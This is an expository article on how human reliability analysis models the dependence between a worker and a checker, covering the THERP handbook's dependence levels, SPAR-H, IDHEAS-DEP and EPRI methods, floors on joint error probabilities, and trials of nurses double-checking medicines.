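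The SPAR-H rule for the third and fourth errors in a sequence gives a third checker some credit, whereas the handbook gives none. The original error counts as the first, so dependence must be at least moderate for a second checker and at least high for a third or fourth. If each checker has a basic probability of 0.10 of missing an error, and the second and third have only the minimum dependence, about 1.3 per cent of errors get past all three. Under the handbook's rule, 5 per cent do.

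*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) restricts the rule because analysts often misapplied it. The rule applies only if the analyst is modelling someone who checks an action as a way of recovering from an error, the checker is standing at the operator's shoulder, and their relationship gives a psychological reason for dependence. The example given is a checker who knows and trusts the operator and doesn't use a form. An analyst with a compelling reason to assume less dependence may set the rule aside but must document the reason.

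The misunderstanding came from the difference between a single step and a whole failure. The handbook applies dependence to small subtasks such as turning a switch, where, according to Whaley and colleagues, dependence is normal and the analyst has to justify leaving it out. SPAR-H mostly deals with larger events, such as a crew's failure to carry out a whole response to an accident. Two of these events can follow one another in a risk model without either being a check on the other, and Whaley and colleagues could not think of a case in the commission's standard plant models where the second was a check on the first. For these larger events, they say the analyst has to justify including dependence, for example by showing that the crew would keep the same mistaken picture of the plant throughout.

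With these restrictions, the second-checker rule rarely changes an estimate. The SPAR-H lookup table already assigns complete dependence to a checker from the same crew who stands beside the operator, so a minimum of moderate or high makes no difference. The rule matters mainly when a third or fourth checker comes from another crew, since the table would assign only moderate dependence, or when the analyst has departed from the table. Whaley and colleagues explicitly allow departures that the analyst can justify.

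### Checks that exist only on paper

Swain and Guttmann's figures apply to checks that people carry out as intended. Their best example of a check that wasn't done as intended comes from an assembly plant that greatly emphasized product quality. At certain stages, the written procedure told the assembler to call an inspector before tightening a part with a torque wrench that had a built-in meter. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedure, watch over the assembler's shoulder, and say whether he agreed with the torque the assembler had applied. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an inspector who did all this would miss an incorrect setting 1 time in 10.

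Instead, the assembler called over a friend who was an inspector, who asked what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler read him the figure from his own procedure. He then pulled on the wrench, watching the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector told him it was enough. Nobody checked either part of the job, because the assembler had supplied the target and the inspector had decided when it was reached. An analyst who gave this inspection its usual credit would underestimate the chance of an uncorrected error by a factor of ten.

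The inspector in this story was present and watching, and the records would presumably have shown a completed inspection, so an analyst would have had to observe the work to discover the problem. Swain and Guttmann therefore advise analysts to estimate what percentage of people carry out a procedure properly. That percentage can greatly affect how much credit to give inspectors. If 1 inspection in 10 went like this one and caught nothing, while the rest missed 10 per cent of errors, inspectors as a group would miss 19 per cent. If half went like this, they would miss 55 per cent, the same as under high dependence.

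The draft has a second table for failures to follow the plant's own rules. It gives a probability of only 0.001 that someone fails to start a required check, and 0.01 that a person neglects a plant policy when nobody is checking on them. The probabilities are much higher for failing to use written maintenance procedures (0.3) and for misusing a checklist (0.5), for instance by carrying out several steps and then ticking them all off together. On these figures, a check is much more likely to go wrong because someone does it badly than because nobody does it. Some reviewers thought even the checklist estimate was too optimistic.

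Swain and Guttmann had seen such habits at several plants. At one, management threatened technicians with loss of pay if they did not follow written procedures step by step. The highly skilled technicians still consulted the procedures only casually, and often had them open at a page that did not describe the work in progress. The problem lessened only when someone cut unnecessary words from the procedures.

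Another plant had an excellent system of numbered tags for equipment that was out of its normal position. One operator, the tagging controller, attached and recorded each tag before maintenance. Afterwards he removed the tags and restored the valves himself. When he was too busy, he removed the tags but asked a supervisor to have someone else restore the valves from a list. Until the valves were restored, anyone passing one had no tag to warn him that it was in the wrong position.

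Supervision can be little better than no check at all. In one of the handbook's examples, a supervisor fails 9 times in 10 to notice that a subordinate has not carried out an instruction.

A supervisor's signature can get even less credit. In another exercise by Bell and Swain, an operator tests an emergency pump, records the flow rate, and then returns the valves and a switch to their normal positions. The supervisor reads the flow rate on the form and confirms that the operator has signed it. Bell and Swain estimate a probability of about 0.01 that the operator fails to restore something, and they give the supervisor no credit for reducing it. The operator records the flow rate before restoring the equipment, so a correct reading can't show that he restored it. Bell and Swain note that some plants wrongly treat such a signature as verification of the test.

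### Does the first person become careless?

Swain and Guttmann conclude from the figures in their table that a check would rarely, if ever, do more harm than good. They call it a misconception that checks can do net harm because workers take less care when they know someone will check their work. For that to happen, the worker would have to make more extra errors than the checker catches, and they knew of no such case in the kinds of work that the handbook covers.

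The arithmetic is convincing for a good check. If a checker misses 1 error in 10, the worker would have to become ten times as error-prone to cancel the benefit. If the checker takes his own measurements, the worker would have to become a hundred times as error-prone. The argument is weaker for the least effective checks. When the second person misses half of the errors, the benefit disappears if the first person's error rate doubles. An inspection like the one with the torque wrench has no benefit, so any loss of care by the assembler makes the result worse than if he had worked alone. The same concern arises in hospitals, where two nurses who share a check may each rely on the other.

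## How well founded are the five levels, and what could replace them?

Swain and Guttmann chose their fractions for low, moderate and high dependence by judging which answers looked believable, and they expected someone to revise them once data existed. But analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park point out that the alternatives proposed since then have mostly been used only in research. In July 2026 they presented a first attempt to estimate the fractions from counts of errors.

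### Estimating dependence from failure counts

The general equation sets the conditional failure probability at p + a(1 − p), where p is the basic probability and a the degree of dependence. Anyone who can observe the conditional probability can solve for a. If w people fail the first action and m of them also fail the second, then

a = (m/w − p) / (1 − p).

For example, if 20 people fail the first action, 11 of them fail the second, and p is 0.1, then a is 0.45/0.9, or 50 per cent, which is high dependence.

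Yang and Park applied this formula to data that Idaho National Laboratory had collected on simplified reactor simulators. They used only the student operators' data because the professionals rarely made mistakes on such simple equipment. The students followed a written procedure to raise a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent power. Yang and Park list eight pairs of steps as examples. They give the first failures as rates, so the counts below are calculated from those rates.

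| Steps in the procedure | Trials | Failed the first step | Failed both | Reported degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 8.4 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 53% |
| 4.1 and 9.2 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4.4.1 and 4.4.2 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 5.2 and 6.3.1 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 53% |
| 6.3.1 and 6.3.2 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 6.3.2 and 8.3 | 15 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 8.4 and 8.7.1 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 8.4 and 9.2 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 25% |

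The two figures of 53 per cent should probably be 50 per cent. In both cases, half of the students who failed the first step also failed the second, but the calculation seems to divide one count by 15 trials and the other by 16.

Every estimate is above the handbook's value for moderate dependence, but the samples are far too small to show that the handbook's lower levels are too low. One failure among five people is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent, which includes low, moderate and high dependence. The examples also all come from pairs in which at least one student failed both steps, and a pair with no joint failures would have given an estimate of zero.

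The basic probability is another problem. Yang and Park reasoned that every action in the experiment already depended on earlier ones, so the data couldn't supply a value free of dependence. They assumed 0.001, the standard SPAR-H figure for an action. But the students failed step 8.4 in a third of trials. If a third were the right basic probability for that step, the first estimate in the table would fall from about 50 per cent to 25. Any dependence inflates the overall failure rate, so the right value probably lies between 0.001 and a third. Even so, 0.001 looks much too low for novices on an unfamiliar simulator, and too low a value raises the estimates.

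Yang and Park also looked for conditions associated with stronger dependence. In their regression, estimated dependence was 26 percentage points lower when the two steps used different areas of the display, and 40 points lower when they were different types of task. It was 28 points higher when the steps required different kinds of thinking, such as a diagnosis followed by an action. They suggest that such steps may be successive phases of one continuous task. Whether two steps were on the same page of the procedure made no significant difference.

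The regression also overstates the evidence because it treats the pairs as separate observations. Judging by the reported significance levels, it covered several dozen pairs, but Yang and Park defined only 11 actions, so the same actions and the same students must recur from pair to pair. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary and are adding data.

Better estimates will take a lot of data. Measuring a conditional probability of 0.15 to within 0.05 either way would take about 200 first failures. If people get the first action wrong 1 time in 100, observing that many failures would take about 20,000 trials.

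Even a precise result from this design would be weak evidence about checking. Each pair consists of two actions by one student, so both can fail because the student is weak or misread the procedure. A checker is a different person, who may be more competent or may read the procedure correctly. But a checker may also trust the first person's work, and the experiment does not reproduce that trust.

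### The missing negative half

When the formula gives a negative degree of dependence, Yang and Park replace it with zero, so they can't detect cases in which failing one action makes people more careful on the next. The handbook has the same gap, which Swain and Guttmann justified by pointing to the cooperative habits of people in nuclear plants.

Herberger and Boring object to this omission, and also argue that the handbook's equations can break the laws of probability. If event A has a probability of 0.7 and event B a probability of 0.04, B can occur in at most 0.04/0.7, or 5.7 per cent, of the cases where A occurs. Complete dependence in the handbook would make it 100 per cent. This objection holds if 0.04 is B's overall probability. In the handbook, however, 0.04 would be the basic probability of a task considered alone, and dependence may raise the overall probability above it. The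 conflict also disappears when the second failure is at least as likely as the first, which is usual with a checker, who misses errors more often than a technician makes them.

Herberger and Boring propose a scale that covers both positive and negative dependence. High positive dependence puts the conditional probability halfway from its value under independence to the largest value that the two overall rates allow. Intermediate dependence puts it a quarter of the way, and low dependence an eighth. The negative levels use the same fractions of the distance down to the smallest possible value. Herberger and Boring give no measurements to support these fractions either.

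In the shut valve example, the technician fails 1 time in 100 and the checker's independent failure probability is 0.1. The proposed scale changes the checker's probability to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21 for the three positive levels, and to 0.05, 0.075 and 0.09 for the negative ones. High negative dependence halves the probability, while complete positive dependence raises it tenfold, to 1. Ignoring negative dependence therefore causes a much smaller error than ignoring positive dependence would, and the error is on the cautious side.

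### SPAR-H and the mistaken picture

SPAR-H keeps the handbook's fractions, and its lookup table sets the level from facts about crew, timing, location and new cues. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, Whaley and Kelly (2012) attribute dependence in large failures, such as a crew's failure to respond to an accident, to a mistaken picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. The facts in the table matter in their account because time lets people forget that picture, and a new place, crew or alarm may make them reassess it.

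None of this guarantees independence, since a whole organisation can share a mistaken belief across shifts. Whaley and Kelly argue that dependence ends only when information changes people's understanding, which it does not do if they explain it away. So a first failure makes the next action more likely to fail if the operator misdiagnosed the situation, but not if he understood it and his hand slipped.

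Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with an incident at a shut-down reactor. A relief valve stuck open, and about 2,000 gallons of coolant drained away before operators stopped the loss, within 17 minutes. The risk assessment considered what would have happened if the operators had failed to recognise the leak. They would then have had 70 minutes to start injecting water. Whaley and Kelly assign zero dependence between failing to recognise the leak and failing to inject water, because the falling level would eventually have disturbed the cooling pumps and set off alarms.

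The lookup table could give very different results for the same crew in the same control room. If an analyst counts 70 minutes as close in time, dependence is complete and the chance of failing to inject water is 1. If not, the alarms count as additional cues, dependence is moderate, and the chance of failure is 0.144, using a basic probability of 0.001 for illustration. With zero dependence, it is 0.001.

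Analysts may depart from the table, so their reasons matter more here than the table does. Whaley and Kelly's conclusion holds only if the crew believes the alarms, but the crew may have reached this point in the scenario by disbelieving the level indication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), cites the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, in which operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

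### Asking what the first failure changes

The commission's staff have since developed a method that does not use the five levels. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) tell the analyst to work out how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action. The method applies to two failures in the same accident sequence with no relevant success between them, because a success would normally break the dependence.

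The analyst first checks for complete dependence, which requires that both actions use the same procedure, that a fault in the procedure probably caused the first failure, and that nobody has a chance to recover from the fault between the two actions. If any of these conditions fails, the analyst checks whether the actions involve the same function or system, come close together in time, involve the same people, take place in the same location or use the same procedure. If none of these five relationships applies, the method adds no dependence.

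Otherwise the analyst can make a quick screening estimate. Each relationship has a list of ways in which the first failure might make the second action harder, and the analyst strikes out those that don't apply. Each one left gets a low, medium or high impact value, with high as the default when information is lacking. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022), in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis*, summarise these values. A first failure that distorts the crew's picture of a shared system adds 0.05, 0.1 or 0.3. A shared procedure can add up to 0.35, but a shared location never more than 0.02. The conditional failure probability is then

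1 − (1 − p)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…,

where p is the second action's basic probability and each d is an impact value.

Suppose a crew fails to start one cooling pump and must then start another that serves the same purpose. The basic probability of failing is 0.01. The first failure has inclined the crew towards a wrong strategy (0.05) and put them under moderate extra stress (0.01). They have between two and three times as long as they need, which contributes a further 0.01. The conditional failure probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.078, somewhat above the handbook's value for low dependence.

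If the first failure came from a mistaken belief about the plant that also guides the second action, the 0.05 becomes 0.3 and the result rises to 0.32. If separate instruments are likely to correct that belief, the analyst can remove the item, and the result falls to 0.03. An engineer can see from these figures which change would help most, but not from a rating of "moderate dependence".

The screening method's arithmetic is closer to the handbook's than it looks. The analyst combines the impact values into a single number, 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…, and uses it as *a* in the general equation, in place of the handbook's five fixed fractions. In the first version of the example, this number is 0.069, a degree of dependence of about 7 per cent.

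Those parts are no better supported by measurements of how one failure affects another. Kichline and colleagues adapted them from a companion method, IDHEAS-ECA, which uses them to describe how poor conditions affect a single action. An analyst who has used IDHEAS-ECA can do a detailed analysis and recalculate the second action's failure probability from scratch under the changed conditions. The guidance also poorly fits a check by a second person. Its closest equivalent to a checker's trust in a colleague is groupthink within a crew, which it treats as a case of the same people performing both actions.

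Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) model the causes of dependence directly in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*. In their network, a first failure can worsen later conditions, for example by raising stress. It can also be evidence of a condition that already existed, such as a confusing procedure. The second mechanism explains the earlier example with misleading valve indicators. The technician's failure makes it more likely that the valve has such an indicator, and this alone raises the checker's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.33. The calculation doesn't use a level of dependence, but someone has to estimate how common each condition is and how much it affects each person.

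### EPRI's search for credible causes

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, had a more practical complaint about its earlier method. Analysts had to list every combination of human failures that could lead to an accident and treat each as dependent unless they could justify otherwise, and a single plant model can produce tens of thousands of combinations. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement that EPRI published in 2025.

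The analyst now starts by grouping actions that serve the same safety function or support system, then writes a short account of how one cause could make every action in a group fail. If no believable account covers them all, the analyst regroups them. The analyst then adds one extra event to the risk model for each group, with its own probability. If that event happens, every action in the group fails. Engineers treat common-cause failures of equipment in much the same way.

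Thornsbury and colleagues work through seven actions that protect the seals of a reactor's coolant pumps. The simpler way to estimate the shared event's probability is to use the lowest probability of a thinking error among the actions, here 0.00014. This method is meant for actions whose probabilities lie within a factor of ten of each other, but these probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 200, so the analyst assesses the shared event directly.

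In the direct assessment, no ordinary cause of failure is worth counting, because the operators have several alarms and several routes through their procedures. The remaining possibility is that the crew concentrates on the wrong problem. EPRI recommends a probability of 0.0005 for this when there is less than an hour to recover, and 0.00005 when there is more time and extra staff can arrive. Thornsbury and colleagues leave the choice between 0.00014 and 0.0005 to a later comparison with other events. They mention a fire at the Robinson plant during which the crew neglected seal cooling.

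The probability chosen for the shared event visibly affects dependence. Two of the seven actions are starting a standby cooling-water pump, which fails with probability 0.0037, and starting an alternative charging pump, which fails with probability 0.035. If they are independent, both fail 1.3 times in 10,000. Adding a shared event with probability 0.0005 raises this to 6.3 in 10,000. The second action then fails 15 per cent of the time when the first has failed, close to the handbook's 17 per cent for moderate dependence. If the shared event's probability is 0.00014, that figure is 7 per cent, slightly less than under low dependence.

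Reviewers examined the method in April 2026 and found no fundamental flaw, but they asked for more documentation of the technical basis for identifying the groups. That request seems right, because the new method can understate dependence. In the older approach, analysts had to argue for independence, so lazy analysis overstated dependence. In the new one, a shared cause that nobody thinks of adds nothing to the group's estimate. EPRI guards against this by attaching a further event to almost every human response to an accident, to represent whatever the analysts have missed.

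### Should joint probabilities have a floor?

This extra event is a version of an old precaution. Swain and Guttmann told analysts to reconsider the level of dependence when a joint failure probability looked suspiciously low. Later guidance added a numerical threshold, which *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) traces to the commission's guide to good practice in HRA. The guide suggests that analysts justify any combined probability below about 1 in 100,000 for all the human failures in one accident sequence, because they can hardly rule out dependent causes that their models omit, such as a heart attack in the control room.

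Some later guidance relaxed the floor to 1 in a million, and many analysts treated the floor as absolute. According to the NRC handbook, the guide's floor was meant mainly to make analysts think about dependence. The handbook permits lower values where there is good reason to expect little or no dependence, but in assessments of inspection findings, analysts should first consult an HRA expert about matters such as new indications, a change of shift or an intervening success. EPRI's own 2010 guidance sets floors of 1 in 100,000 for low dependence and 1 in a million for very low dependence, with no floor when the failures meet its criteria for independence.

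Presley and colleagues give three arguments for a floor. Software that calculates plant risk discards very improbable sequences, so if an analyst wrongly assumes independence, it can discard an important sequence before any reviewer sees it. Methods for assessing dependence also vary so much in quality that very low results deserve little confidence. And no current method covers certain influences on a crew, such as illness or a poor safety culture.

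Their main argument against a uniform floor is that it counts the same cause more than once. Suppose two accident sequences begin with the same event and share two of their three human errors. Each combination of errors has a calculated probability below 1 in 100,000, so the analyst raises both to that floor, for a total of 2 in 100,000. But if the floor stands for the chance of a heart attack, one heart attack would cause the errors in both sequences, and the total should be 1 in 100,000. A floor also gives the same value to a sequence with two chances of recovery and one with five, which misleads anyone who uses the results to plan training. In some plant models, it also greatly lengthens the calculation.

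Presley and colleagues concede that neither 1 in 100,000 nor 1 in a million has any particular technical basis. Both are customary and coincide with thresholds that regulators use for decisions. Newer methods nevertheless use 1 in 100,000. For example, EPRI's figure of 0.0005 for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem starts from the 1 in 100,000 in the 2010 guidance. Thornsbury and colleagues multiply that value by five because it is so uncertain, then by ten because no extra staff can arrive within the hour.

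Presley and colleagues would leave the floor out of the main estimate and apply it afterwards as a test. If the floor doesn't change the decision, the analyst records the result and stops. If it does, the analyst describes in detail how the sequence would unfold and what might make every action in it fail. This keeps the warning the floor provides without treating its value as known. EPRI's newer approach also deals with the double counting, as long as the same extra event appears throughout the model, because the software then counts it only once.

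Neither version of the floor helps much with an ordinary check. If an analyst wrongly treats the technician and the checker in the valve example as independent, the joint failure probability comes out at 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the floor, so comparing the two would not reveal the mistake, even if the checker caught nothing and the true probability were 1 in 100.

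## Does a second nurse catch what the first one missed?

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it. Researchers have watched nurses do this on wards and planted errors for them to find in simulations. These studies provide the kind of data on checkers that Swain and Guttmann lacked for nuclear plants.

In their policies, hospitals often ask for a blind check, which they call an independent double check. The second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and inspects the drug without hearing from the first nurse what to expect. In a primed check, the first nurse shares some of this information, for example by naming the drug and the dose and asking the second nurse to confirm them.

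### What nurses do on the ward

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes two studies that Westbrook and her colleagues carried out with nurses from children's hospitals. In the earlier one, trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney hospital in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses a second nurse had checked then compared what each child received with the child's medical record.

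Hospital policy, which included step-by-step instructions and a flow chart, required a blind check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a blind check on only 36 of them (1 per cent), a primed check on 92.5 per cent, and an incomplete check or none on the rest.

These checks made no measurable difference. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 per 100 without one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error with a check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). That range is consistent with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with a benefit as large as the THERP handbook assumes. A checker who missed 1 error in 10 would have cut the rate from 71 per 100 doses to about 7, and one who missed half would have cut it to about 36.

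The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nurses. The researchers counted every departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. They therefore included infusions at the wrong rate, which were not on the policy's list of items for the second nurse to check. If a checker does not look for an error, the conditional failure probability is 1, however independent the checker is. Also, only 231 doses in the comparison lacked a full check, and the nurses had not chosen them at random.

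A second check was optional for another 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk drugs such as creams and vitamins, and nurses asked for one on 416. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. The adjusted odds of an error with a check were 0.71 times those without (0.54 to 0.95). Most of the difference came from wrong doses, at 17 per 100 with a check and 29 without.

Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for these optional checks, which suggests that nurses asked when they were unsure. Swain and Guttmann also expected specially requested checks to be more effective, and estimated that they would catch 95 per cent of errors. But the nurses' optional checks removed only about a fifth of all errors and two-fifths of the dose errors, if the checked and unchecked doses were otherwise comparable.

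### Earlier trials

Before these studies, there was little reliable evidence on whether double checking reduces errors. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no significant association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

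The largest trial in the review covered 129,234 doses on three Australian wards for geriatric assessment and rehabilitation, two of which switched between checks by one nurse and checks by two. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked. The records were almost certainly incomplete, because the researchers relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports. Koyama and colleagues cite studies that put the usual error rate at 20 to 25 per cent of doses, some seventy times the recorded rate. If the records were complete, the second nurse missed about 71 per cent of the errors that would have occurred with one nurse.

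A later trial of insulin injections had a worse flaw. The researchers counted errors from nurses' anonymous reports on the wards with double checks, but from medical records on the wards without them. Any errors that nurses failed to notice or report on the double-checking wards would have made double-checking look better than it was. Even so, the apparent benefit was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for the same nurses giving multiple doses.

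Records of double checks can also hide large gaps. In one British children's hospital, observers watched nurses give 2,000 doses. The nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90 per cent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 per cent of the time.

When researchers plant errors, they know how many there were to catch. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues (2018) asked 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to treat a simulated patient. Some pairs had to give insulin, which their hospital required two nurses to check. The others had to give midazolam, a sedative that only one nurse had to check. The researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for each pair.

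| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Expected from two independent checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 17% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% | 79% |

The last column shows how often a pair would miss each error if the two nurses' checks were independent and each nurse missed it as often as the single-check group did. The actual pairs missed both errors less often than that. The groups handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy. That is a simpler explanation than negative dependence, which would mean that the second nurse was unusually good at finding what the first had missed. Chance could also account for much of the difference in wrong doses, which amounts to seven pairs against two. The trial gives some reason to think that double checks help, but it can't be used to measure how dependent the two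 checks are.

Blind checks in this trial caught both kinds of error more often than primed checks. Koyama and colleagues take this as support for blind checks, although the trial did not assign nurses to blind or primed checking. They add that, according to psychological theory, any priming can substantially lower the checker's chance of finding an error. They cite the THERP handbook for that theory, so this part of the argument for blind checks in hospitals comes from an engineering judgement.

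A few of the second nurses did harm by wrongly reassuring the first nurse or hurrying her along when she voiced a concern. A nurse working alone might have acted on her doubt.

### What nurses say about checking

Armitage (2008), in *Double checking medicines*, examined 991 reports of drug errors from a hospital in northern England and interviewed 40 health professionals there. The reports included errors that had got past a double check, but the hospital did not seem to have examined how the check had gone wrong. Most interviewees described double-checking as inconsistent. Their explanations fell into four groups: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

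Deference and reduced responsibility occur only when a second person is involved. A junior nurse who suspects that a senior colleague has drawn up the wrong dose may keep quiet, and the check then fails even though the junior nurse noticed the error. Reduced responsibility can affect both nurses, because each may count on the other to be careful. Automatic processing and lack of time can spoil any check, including one by a nurse working alone, but they also raise dependence when they affect both nurses at once, as on a short-staffed ward.

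*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that the obstacles to double-checking were mostly practical, such as interruptions, crowded medication rooms, heavy workloads and having no colleague free. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record who checked what all raised compliance in some hospitals. But researchers often measure compliance by whether a nurse recorded a second check, and the Sydney wards were already doing well by that measure.

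The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation, is more optimistic about blind checks. Its *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* cites studies in which such checks caught up to 95 per cent of errors. At that rate, a second nurse would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This calculation is valid only if the 95 per cent refers to errors that a first nurse has really made or missed, and the figure is the best result rather than a typical one. In its reply to Koyama and colleagues, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, ISMP accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends using double checks selectively.

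### A trial of blind pairs

The second study that Westbrook describes, which her group published in March 2026, tested blind checks directly. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations with two nurses in each. Every nurse prepared some sets of medicines with a single check and others as half of a blind pair, in random order. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error across 1,160 doses.

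Nurses working alone found 66.3 per cent of the errors (95 per cent confidence interval 60.9 to 71.4), and blind pairs found 77.7 per cent (72.9 to 81.9). After statistical adjustment, the pairs' detection rate was 1.11 times that of single nurses (1.01 to 1.21).

Blind pairs found more errors than single checkers only among experienced nurses. Nurses with at least five years in clinical work found 63.2 per cent of errors alone and 82.5 per cent in blind pairs, an adjusted ratio of 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44). Early-career nurses found 73.0 per cent alone and 67.0 per cent in pairs. That fall was not significant, and the adjusted ratio of 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) is close to no difference.

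Both nurses in a pair were looking for errors that the researchers had planted, so in the handbook's terms they were a first and a second checker. A single nurse missed 34 per cent of the errors, which is more than three times the handbook's estimate of 10 per cent for a routine check with written procedures but below the handbook's upper bound of 50 per cent.

### The degree of dependence

These rates allow an estimate of dependence, which is a separate calculation and not part of the trial's own analysis. Suppose that the first nurse in a pair misses an error as often as a nurse alone, with probability 0.337. Both nurses missed 22.3 per cent of the errors. The second nurse therefore missed 0.223/0.337, or 66 per cent, of the errors that the first had missed. The formula for the degree of dependence then gives

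a = (0.662 − 0.337) / (1 − 0.337) = 0.49.

THERP sets high dependence at 50 per cent. The table shows the share of errors a pair of nurses would find at each of THERP's dependence levels, based on how well nurses in each group did alone.

| Share of errors found | All nurses | Experienced | Early-career |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nurse, observed | 66.3% | 63.2% | 73.0% |
| Pair with zero dependence | 88.6% | 86.5% | 92.7% |
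| Pair with low dependence | 87.5% | 85.3% | 91.7% |
| Pair with moderate dependence | 85.5% | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| Pair with high dependence | 77.5% | 74.8% | 82.9% |
| Pair with complete dependence | 66.3% | 63.2% | 73.0% |
| Pair, observed | 77.7% | 82.5% | 67.0% |

For all nurses together, the handbook's equation for high dependence gives a figure within a quarter of a percentage point of the observed result. This agreement supports Swain and Guttmann's judgement that a second checker of a routine task is highly dependent on the first, even in a setting they did not consider.

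The rounded conditional failure probability of one-half is less accurate here because it approximates the full equation only when the basic probability is near zero. With a basic probability of 0.337, the full equation gives 0.67.

For experienced nurses, the same calculation gives 17 per cent dependence, close to the 14 per cent for moderate dependence. The second nurse in these pairs caught about half of the errors the first had missed.

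Neither estimate is precise. The overall figure of 49 per cent is based on the two detection rates, whose ratio is 1.17, but the adjusted ratio is 1.11. If single nurses find 66.3 per cent of errors and pairs find 1.11 times as many, the degree of dependence is 67 per cent, or 38 to 97 per cent across the ratio's confidence interval. That range is consistent with high dependence and almost everything above it, but not with moderate dependence. For experienced nurses, the adjusted ratio gives 29 per cent, with a range from negative dependence to 70 per cent, so the match with the moderate level could easily be due to chance.

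The calculation also pools the errors as if all were equally hard to find, but difficulty can vary widely. In a simulation of chemotherapy checks that Koyama and colleagues cite, ten nurses used two versions of a checklist. They found 80 to 90 per cent of the mistakes in how a colleague had programmed a pump, about half of the mismatches between the order and the drug label, and none of the errors of clinical judgement. If some errors were this much harder to find than others, two nurses would miss many of the same ones even if neither influenced the other, which may explain some of the 49 per cent.

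A simulation also differs from a ward. The trial had more than one chance to find an error for every two doses, at least twice the usual rate that Koyama and colleagues report. The factory inspectors in the handbook did worst when defects were rare, so nurses on a ward may miss a larger share of errors than these nurses did. It is harder to predict whether dependence would also be higher. Long runs of correct doses would give the second nurse more reason to trust the first, but a ward might offer clues that a simulation lacks, such as a parent who questions a dose.

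### Less effort in pairs

No THERP dependence level can account for the early-career result. Even under complete dependence, the second checker only fails to catch what the first missed, so a pair should find as many errors as one nurse. These pairs missed 33 per cent of errors, compared with 27 per cent for nurses working alone. By the calculation above, the second nurse would have missed 122 per cent of what the first had missed, which is impossible. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial also produced evidence that the first check got worse.

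Psychologists use the term social loafing for people's tendency to make less effort when they share a task. The researchers measured it by comparing each nurse's results when checking alone with the results when going first in a blind pair. Early-career nurses found 26 per cent more errors alone. If they found 73 per cent alone, they found only about 58 per cent when they went first. The second nurse then raised the total to 67 per cent. In other words, the presence of a second nurse cost the pair about 15 errors in every 100 and recovered about 9. (These figures combine separately reported results, so they are approximate.)

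By this calculation, the second nurse missed 78 per cent of the errors that the first had missed, which is a degree of dependence of about 70 per cent. The novices' pairs therefore had both a weaker first check and a second check that missed most of the same errors. Swain and Guttmann said they knew of no case in which a check did more harm than good in this way.

Westbrook reports that nurses in general were 10 per cent less likely to detect errors when they worked in pairs. This must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs together found more errors than single nurses. If first checkers found 10 per cent fewer errors than they did alone, their detection rate was about 60 per cent. The overall estimate of dependence would then be too high, because it was calculated as if the first nurse did as well as a nurse alone. The second nurse would have missed 55 per cent of the errors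 the first had missed, not 66 per cent, and the degree of dependence would fall from 49 to 33 per cent.

Reduced effort explains only part of why the pairs found fewer errors than two independent checkers would. If the first nurse caught 60 per cent of errors and the second independently caught 66 per cent, the pair would find 86 per cent. If the second nurse slackened as much as the first and also caught 60 per cent, the pair would find 84 per cent. The actual pairs found 78 per cent, so the two nurses tended to miss the same errors.

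The 49 per cent figure covers both effects, so it is enough for an analyst who only needs to know how many errors get through. A hospital that wants better checks has to address each effect separately, because making the second nurse more independent would not restore the first nurse's effort, and holding the first nurse more clearly responsible would do little about errors that both nurses find hard to see.

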